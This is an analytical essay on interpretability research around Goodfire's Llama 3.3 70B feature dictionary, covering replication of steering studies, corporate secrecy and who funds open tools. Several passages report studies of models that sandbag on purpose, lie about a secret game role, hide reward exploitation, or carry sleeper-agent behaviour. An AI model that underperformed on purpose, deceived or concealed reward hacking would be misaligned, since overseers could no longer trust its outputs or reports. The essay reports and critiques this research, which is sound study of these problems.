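The two formulas give the same result when the feature is inactive. But if its strength is already 3, adding 2 raises it to 5, while setting it to 2 lowers it. A function's name doesn't show whether Ember's servers added the value or set it.

The scale is also unclear. In Goodfire's earlier research preview, the highest setting was the strongest activation Goodfire had seen for the feature. If Ember worked the same way, a researcher could multiply 0.6 by the highest activation on the feature's Neuronpedia page, but the activations there come from a fairly small sample of text, so their maximum may be lower than Goodfire's.

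A rough conversion may be good enough because the reported effect is so large, at 80 percentage points. With only 20 trials per condition and the same underlying rates, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. A group with the hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model could quickly test a range of strengths.

A repeat would also clear up some questions about the original. For the combined test, the reported statistic follows from the two rates:

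$$z = \frac{0.96 - 0.16}{\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 \times \tfrac{2}{50}}} \approx 8.06.$$

Berg and colleagues report the same value for the curves of all six single features, probably by mistake, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is for each feature alone.

They also tested the steered model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. They take this as a sign that the features track honesty. But strong steering can damage a model's knowledge, as Goodfire's pirate experiment showed, and comparing the two steered conditions can't rule that out. Anyone with the published weights can check for such damage by comparing both conditions with the unsteered model and with a model steered equally hard by unrelated features.

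No one seems to have published a replication of the steering experiment, although the materials have been available since before the paper came out. The paper's other experiments may become harder to repeat than this one because they used closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and outsiders will have no copies to run when those companies retire the models.

### Studies that also used the downloaded weights

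A later study from the same company depended much less on Ember. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model detects when steering pushes it off topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while turning up a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, compared with under 1% for four smaller models.

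McKenzie and colleagues used Ember to find features involved in these restarts. They took Llama's normal answers to 38 prompts and made a second set by shuffling the answers so that none matched its prompt. Ember's contrast function picked out 26 features that responded differently to the two sets. For the remaining work, the researchers used their own software to steer the model and switch off features. When they switched off the 26 features, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off randomly chosen features with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts.

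Without Ember, nobody can rerun the original search. A researcher could do a similar one by calculating each feature's average activation on the two sets of answers and ranking the features by the difference, as DeLeeuw and colleagues did with the downloaded 70B dictionary. The list might not match the original 26 features because Ember may have used a different ranking method.

This matters little for the main finding, because the paper's appendix lists the 26 features and the code is public, so others can test those features directly. McKenzie and colleagues also switched the features off on 20 new prompts, which reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%. That result doesn't depend on how they found the features.

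Working with the weights also made the group more cautious about what the features mean. The group had first called the features "off-topic detectors", but on closer inspection, about half were more active on matching answers than on shuffled ones. Some of Goodfire's labels didn't fit the name either, and the group dropped it after comments from reviewers.

The study still relies on one hosted product, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to score the answers. Anthropic may retire that model too. McKenzie and colleagues reduced the risk by having four other models score a sample of 1,000 answers. Llama 3.3 70B had the most successful restarts in all four sets of scores.

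The published weights can also supply a check that an earlier study lacked. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers told Llama to do badly on purpose in a test of knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its score fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 features they had picked through Ember, and measured how much of the lost score came back:

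$$R = \frac{\text{steered score} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

The best features recovered about 25%, which corresponds to a score of about 26%. The test's questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Steering may therefore only have disrupted Llama's attempt to choose wrong answers. A feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, which suggests the same explanation, and the researchers suspected that they might only be adding noise. A reader asked for a comparison with a random direction at layer 50, which can be run without Ember.

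DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's dashboard to test whether steering could make Llama honest. They gave it a secret role in a party game, and it lied when the other players asked which side it was on. It kept lying when the researchers turned deception features all the way down or all the way up. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped Llama from mentioning them, as expected.

One feature in this test was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label that also appears among the six features Berg and colleagues used. When Berg and colleagues turned this feature down, Llama became more likely to say it was conscious, which they link to honesty. Turning it down in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game didn't make Llama honest about its role. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the prompts and strengths differed and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings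 preliminary. With the feature's number, one group could run both tests under the same conditions.

Goodfire's decision to offer its labels only through its hosted service also limited what DeLeeuw and colleagues could report. In a second experiment, they looked for features that distinguish answers in which Llama carries out an insider trade from answers in which it refuses. For the 8B model, they got labelled features through the API and could report that feature 10,180, "securities market regulation", was among the most informative. For the 70B model, they used the downloaded file, which has no labels, and could show only that the two groups of answers looked different. The paper appeared in September 2025, about two months before Neuronpedia published labels for the 70B dictionary.

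The same group lost more when Hugging Face closed its free website HuggingChat than it did to Goodfire. The group was running experiments on the site at the time, and the records of many trials disappeared, including every trial for at least two open models. Researchers may lose their results in such a closure even though an open model's weights remain available.

### The dictionary after Ember

Neuronpedia announced support for Goodfire's 70B dictionary in its November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, and said that users had asked for it. At first, users could read feature pages and test which features were active on their own prompts. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. The two services overlapped for more than two months, so researchers with access to both could have recorded the Neuronpedia numbers of the features they had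 used on Ember.

Neuronpedia's main page for the dictionary, *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, lists Goodfire's published weights file as its source, so a feature should have the same number on the site as in the download. Researchers can look at a feature in a browser and then run a larger experiment on their own hardware.

Neuronpedia users can carry out some of the Berg experiment in a browser by steering the model while asking it the published question. The TruthfulQA part would be tedious to run by hand because it has 817 questions in three conditions, or 2,451 answers. A script on a rented processor would suit that part better.

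Some later work identifies its features by number from the start. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studies a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Its sequel, *When are concealment features learned*, says the comparison used 3,573 pairs of answers, one concealing the behaviour and one admitting it. The sequel follows four features, identified by number, through three stages of the model's training. Feature 33,404, for example, was absent in the original Llama. These feature numbers are consistent with Goodfire's 65,536-feature dictionary. A reader who doubts that feature 53,054 stands for "appreciative" deflection can check which passages activate it.

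### Work that never becomes public

Researchers can repeat the Ember studies, at least in part, because their authors published them and Goodfire published the dictionary. When a company does interpretability work for a customer, it is unlikely to publish either a study or a dictionary. The customer often wants to keep its model and data confidential, so outsiders lack the model as well as the dictionary, features and prompts. Goodfire's home page outlines the problem and result in a robotics case, for example, but readers can't test its claim that certain features caused the unstable behaviour.

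Companies also have a reason to publicise customer projects that went well. If Goodfire tried a method on five customers' models and it worked on one, other researchers would benefit from hearing about all five. Some partners agree to share results, as the Mayo Clinic did with EVEE's genetic predictions. But a prediction for a genetic variant is easier to share than a method that gives a customer a competitive advantage.

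Such a method may be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unlike a patent, which requires its owner to describe the invention and eventually expires, a trade secret can stay undisclosed indefinitely, though competitors may use the idea if they discover it independently. The hand-written instructions for Goodfire's Silico agent are an example of know-how that a company can sell without publishing.

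A critic expected the leading AI developers to become major customers of Goodfire, which had just published *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath. McGrath replied on LessWrong in February 2026 that this was very unlikely for commercial reasons. He argued that there are few such developers and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. At that price, a developer would have good reason to build the technique itself, since the work is close to what it already does. Good techniques would probably also require major changes to the developer's training system, which Goodfire could hardly make without revealing how the techniques work.

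This is a version of a problem economists associate with Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. The problem gives Goodfire a reason to keep its best training methods secret until it has a deal. The critic accepted the point about intellectual property but doubted that the techniques would need such large changes, because a developer could add some of them late in training.

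McGrath did not rule out selling to leading developers altogether. He mentioned tools that monitor a model while it runs, which he considered almost certainly harmless, and methods that improve safety with only a small gain in capability. He also said that a good safety technique is worthless if nobody uses it when it matters, and admitted that he hadn't worked out how Goodfire's techniques would reach the developers who need them.

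The critic also said Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath called the concern fair but declined to give details. He said Goodfire no longer included non-disparagement terms in its default paperwork, and accepted that not saying more would make it harder for the critic to trust the company.

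That is an improvement for new employees, but McGrath did not say whether Goodfire had released earlier employees from their agreements, or whether it still used such terms in special cases. An ordinary confidentiality agreement stops a former employee from revealing unpublished results or a customer's name, while a non-disparagement agreement can also stop them from saying that a published result is weak. Former employees are often the only outsiders who know which experiments failed. If an agreement is secret, readers can't tell whether a former employee has no criticism or isn't allowed to voice it. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Goodfire has used an agreement to hide a failed result.

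### Authority that outsiders can't check

Even published research can leave outsiders dependent on a company. Moller's *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* (April 2026) argues that companies gain authority by explaining their own models. Her first example, an Anthropic article about representations of emotions inside Claude, has a "Try Claude" button at the top. In a footnote, she mentions Goodfire as a company that sells a way to understand models instead of the models themselves.

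Moller is mainly concerned about access. Only the developers can study the internals of the most important models, so outsiders turn to questions they can answer from the outputs, and the deepest explanations come from companies with a financial interest in making their models look understandable and safe.

Moller sees both an empirical and an institutional argument in nearly every major result. The empirical argument is that a certain mechanism exists in the model. The institutional argument is that the model can therefore be understood and controlled, and that the company is the right one to do it. Her example is Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survive safety training. Anthropic showed that the problem could exist, then developed probes to detect it. She accepts that research programmes normally develop this way, but points out that each step also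 makes the company seem more necessary.

Moller wants readers to ask what a company's result actually shows, what access it required, and whether it makes the company more accountable or only more trusted. She does not dismiss corporate research or accuse the companies of inventing results. Her essay ends with an invitation to subscribe to *Interpreted*, her new publication about who explains AI, so she also stands to gain if readers share her concern.

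The companies' own releases counter part of her argument. DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's product to argue that the product's deception labels were a poor guide to lying, and McKenzie and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary to question the labels further. People outside Goodfire can therefore criticize its explanations of Llama. The model in the concealment studies also originated in company research. Anthropic first created a model with a hidden objective to test auditing methods, and researchers later built a version on Llama and released its weights, training data and tools. Outsiders can now compare auditing methods on a model whose hidden objective they know.

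Published methods have also led to results that a company might not have wanted. Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect a concept inserted into their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another LessWrong post, describes a test that found no such ability in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. This counts against the idea that every large chat model has it. The post also cites a study that used a more sensitive measure and found weaker signs of it in a Qwen model.

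Moller's argument is stronger when the question is about Claude itself. The post's author suspects that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. But as with the Haiku findings, outsiders can't run the experiment on Claude to check.

A company that publishes a dictionary still influences which questions outsiders ask. McKenzie and colleagues got better results steering Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33, but they had to use directions that Goodfire learned at layer 50. They attributed this mismatch to the lack of public dictionaries for models of that size.

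## Whether commercial money pays for tools that researchers reuse

Companies have paid for several of the field's most useful free releases, including Gemma Scope and Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary. How much credit to give commercial funding depends on why the companies paid and whether a university or charity would otherwise have paid instead.

### Why a company gives a tool away

A free tool advertises its makers. Goodfire's announcement of its latest funding round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, invites readers to apply for jobs and organisations to ask about custom models. People who have used Goodfire's dictionaries are probably more likely to do either. Anthropic's fellowship programme, which produced circuit-tracer, lets the company see how people work before offering them jobs. Interpretability work also teaches skills useful in better-paid parts of machine learning,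 so some people a company trains may later work on its products. Researchers disagree about whether companies plan for this.

Releasing a tool for free as advertising stops being worthwhile when a company has enough job applicants, or when customers would pay for the tool. Goodfire released its Llama dictionaries while it was selling a service that made them easier to use. By the time it trained a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, it was selling its researchers' skill. It published an account of the engineering, which demonstrates that skill, but did not release the dictionary.

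Google and Alibaba have another reason to pay for dictionaries: they publish open models and want researchers to choose them over a rival's. Someone who wants to study a model's features will prefer a model that already has dictionaries. Economists call the dictionary and the model complements, because they are worth more together. This would explain why Google's suites cover only Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope covers only Qwen. The motive disappears if a company stops publishing open models. It also weakens as each model ages. Google gains little from a better dictionary for Gemma 2 now that it promotes Gemma 4.

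Companies may also hope that outsiders will improve what they release, though rivals can use those improvements too. After Anthropic published circuit tracing, Fudan's OpenMOSS team extended the idea to attention, and Anthropic can learn from that work for free. Code benefits more than dictionaries, because a user can fix a bug in a few lines but can't easily repair a weights file. A company will lose interest if outsiders contribute little, or if its internal version has changed so much that their improvements no longer fit.

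The last motive is a reputation for safety. When Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. Such a claim is easier to believe if outsiders can try the company's tools. The company has less reason to release them if its customers and regulators stop caring about safety, or if it expects outsiders to find something embarrassing.

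Companies that release tools to improve their reputation or attract recruits have more incentive to release new tools than to maintain existing ones. A company gets most of the attention on the day it announces a tool, and very little for fixing it a year later.

### Goodfire's $207 million

Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in early 2026. Menlo Ventures led the second round, which Anthropic joined, and B Capital led the third, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

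Goodfire said the $50 million would support its research and the development of Ember. It also planned more research previews, and a month later it published the dictionary behind Paint With Ember. When it announced the $150 million round, Goodfire described a platform for designing and monitoring models, scientific discovery with partners such as the Mayo Clinic, and continued basic research. It made no commitment to release dictionaries or software.

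Goodfire published its two Llama dictionaries in January 2025, three months before the $50 million round, so the $7 million round presumably paid for them. They are the Goodfire files that outside researchers have used most. With 20 times as much money, Goodfire has since published research and the free EVEE predictions, but no comparable dictionary for a language model.

Most of this money comes from investors, who expect a return. Customers also pay, but Silico was not yet making much money, according to Balsam. Goodfire could easily cut free releases if its income disappoints. If the company does well, it will have more to spend on them but also more trade secrets to protect.

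### What the dictionaries cost in money

Google contributes computing and staff instead of cash, so its spending has to be estimated. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the first Gemma Scope used over 20% of that. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum. The project would then need

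$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.1 \times 10^{23}}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.55 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 43{,}000 \text{ processor-hours}.$$

At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that is about $130,000. Storage could easily cost more. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge, storing all 20 PiB of Google's activations would cost about $450,000 a month. The 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month. Google surely pays less than this, and a group that generated activations during training could avoid most of the storage. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which may well have been the largest expense.

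A dictionary for one layer is much cheaper. Collecting the activations for Goodfire's Kimi K2 Thinking dictionary took 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at the same rental rate. The actual cost was probably higher, and a group still learning the process would also pay for many failed attempts. Even so, hardware costs can't be the main reason so few organisations have published dictionaries for very large models. Goodfire had engineers who could do this work, which few university groups have.

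### The grants behind the shared software

Charities have paid for much of the software that connects these dictionaries to their users. One of the main funders is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid $5.36 million to 141 grantees in 11 months, an average of about $38,000 each. Such a fund could afford the computing for the first Gemma Scope, which would have cost as much as three to four average grants, but a month's storage at list price would have cost as much as another twelve.

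Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that includes the fund's grants, lists $90,000 for Bryce Meyer to spend a year as TransformerLens's main maintainer and make large changes to its code. Much of the field uses this library, but charity had to pay for its maintenance even though the cost was small by commercial standards. At that rate, Goodfire's $150 million would pay for more than 1,600 years of maintenance.

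When Lin made Neuronpedia's code public, he thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but did not say how much each had given. He also thanked OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose data and code he had used for the first version of the site. OpenAI had dissolved that team in May 2024, ten months before the code release.

The fundraising page, *Decode*, gives no total either. It takes donations through Ashgro, an organisation that hosts the project, and names one donor, Chanin, who also works on SAELens. These sources don't show how much Decode Research spends in a year or how long its money would last, which would matter to anyone who depends on Neuronpedia.

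Some of Decode Research's other income comes through Manifund, where donors can give experienced researchers a budget to distribute. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Decode asked for money to make Neuronpedia's pages for the first Gemma Scope. It had already made about 20% of the pages and had agreed the amount of the request with a funder. Google had paid to train the features, but Decode sought donations to help make them easy to look up.

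A separate request, Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, was fully funded. The funder praised Lin's engineering but was sorry that Decode's main member with a research background was leaving, and hoped Chanin would fill the gap. Manifund lists the project among those Neel Nanda has supported from his budget. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so a Google employee directed charitable money, not Google's, to software that also makes Google's dictionaries more useful.

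### Who paid for the tools that others use

Download counts are a poor measure of reuse because one automated experiment may fetch the same file hundreds of times. The table instead lists some of the projects that have built on or tested each tool, except for circuit-tracer, where it gives a usage figure published by Neuronpedia.

| Tool | Who paid | Evidence of reuse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google | Transcoders in the first circuit-tracer; dictionaries in work by Leask and colleagues, *FADE* and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 2025–2026 |
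| Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary | Goodfire | *AuditBench*; studies by DeLeeuw and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues | 2025–2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic, with Decode Research's work on the website | Almost 5,000 graphs in two weeks | June 2025 |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes | *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*; *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 2026 |
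| Neuronpedia | Grants and donations | Feature pages for Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Goodfire; results browser for *SAEBench* | 2025–2026 |
| SAELens | Grants and donations | Google's loading instructions for Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 |
| TransformerLens | Grants | Original software for running models in circuit-tracer | May 2025 |
| Delphi and sparsify | EleutherAI, a non-profit | Labels on Neuronpedia; *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* | 2026 |

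Companies paid for three of the eight items in the table. Two of these are dictionaries, and the third applies a method that Anthropic developed on its own closed model. Universities, charities and a non-profit paid for the rest, including all the general-purpose software. Commercial money therefore pays for most large dictionaries and some new methods, but mostly not for the platforms and libraries people need to use them.

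The open models themselves are probably the largest commercial contribution, though the table leaves them out. Google, Meta and Alibaba spent far more training Gemma, Llama and Qwen than anyone has spent on dictionaries for them. Even the non-commercial Llama Scope depends on a model from Meta. Without these companies, researchers would be working mainly on small models such as EleutherAI's Pythia.

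It is harder to judge which tools would exist without their sponsors' money. Something like the smaller half of Gemma Scope probably would, since the Fudan team made Llama Scope within a few months of Google's release, although the team could learn from Google's paper. Full coverage of much larger models probably would not exist, because only Google and Alibaba have achieved it.

A university could have afforded the computing for Goodfire's 70B dictionary, but in 2026 McKenzie and colleagues still found no public alternative at the layer they wanted. Goodfire's contribution was to train the dictionary and publish it. Anthropic's paper describing its method mattered more than the circuit-tracer library. EleutherAI wrote its own version, so open software would probably have appeared without circuit-tracer, but perhaps much later if Anthropic had kept the method to itself.

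Neuronpedia, SAELens and TransformerLens didn't need company funding, though researchers would have less to use them on without companies' models and dictionaries. They are also easier for a charity to support, because a modest grant can pay one developer for a year. Companies depend on these tools too. Google would have had to write its own loading software without SAELens, and without Neuronpedia, Goodfire's 70B dictionary would have had no public labels after Ember.

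### Google's change of priorities

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. In its tests, SAEs had done worse than simple linear probes at recognising harmful requests. But nine months later Google released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite of dictionaries than the first Gemma Scope.

The two decisions are compatible. A team can doubt that improving SAEs is the best use of its own time and still think that many outsiders would benefit from the existing kind. Google also had a reason to support Gemma 3 that didn't depend on its opinion of SAEs. A company's motives for a release can therefore outlast its interest in the underlying research. That is good for users, though it also means they can predict little about releases from outside the company.

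Google has not publicly committed to releasing a suite of feature dictionaries for Gemma 4. The previous suite appeared about nine months after Gemma 3, and the same gap would put a new one in early 2027, so the lack of one so far is little evidence that Google has stopped. If Google does stop, researchers can keep using the existing dictionaries, but only on increasingly old models. A charity could pay for dictionaries for one or two layers of Gemma 4, but to cover every layer it would need a team with unusual skills and probably some help from Google.

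### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most of the dictionaries, and the open models they describe, are on Hugging Face, which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, agreed to buy in September 2026. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives the price as $12,930,300,000 and says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. About $11.9 billion of that price is for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for keeping employees.

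Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had been wary of such dependence. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier and called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Delangue had approached him about the sale.

Nvidia has a plausible reason to keep the site open, because it sells processors and people who download models need hardware to run them. That reason would weaken if the site helped rival chipmakers as much as Nvidia, or if Nvidia came to earn more from its own models and services than from an open market for everyone's. Huang promised that the site would accept models from every developer and support other companies' hardware, and that nobody would need Nvidia's processors to use it.

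Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, lists three commitments from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: that the platform will stay open, that users can go on uploading and downloading what they choose, and that Nvidia will support other chipmakers. It attributes the promise about not needing Nvidia processors to Huang alone, but that promise also appears on Nvidia's corporate blog. A filing makes it awkward for a company to break its commitments, but it doesn't give users a contract that would stop Nvidia from changing its policy years later.

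Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face has not gone through. In October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would gain control over a main route by which AI models reach users, and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. The inquiry doesn't mean that the department will try to block the sale. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which maintains open-source software that helps run supercomputers. AI specialists worried about losing access to that software despite Nvidia's promise to keep it open.

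Huang resigned on 11 November, and Pragya (2026), in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, reported concern that a new leader might care less about open models. Shortly before the resignation, a blogger predicted that Hugging Face would shut down if Huang lost his job, and urged people to download the models they wanted. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!", according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. The site stayed open, and Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he resigned. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators allowed it.

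People who use feature dictionaries have less to fear from Nvidia favouring its own hardware than many other developers do, because a dictionary is a file of numbers that works on any suitable processor. Storage terms are a greater concern for them, since Huang's announcement contains no promise that hosting and downloads will remain free. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* also quotes Nvidia's warning to investors that government restrictions may affect the platform, and a strict rule on content might cover a dictionary with features for dangerous topics.

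Moving the dictionaries elsewhere would be fairly cheap. If Gemma Scope 2 has 1 trillion parameters at four bytes each, it takes up 4 terabytes. Storing that would cost about $80 a month at the price used above, plus a charge for downloads. The licences on Google's and Goodfire's dictionaries allow others to host copies. The base models would need copies too. Someone would also have to change the addresses in SAELens, probably the few people at Decode Research.
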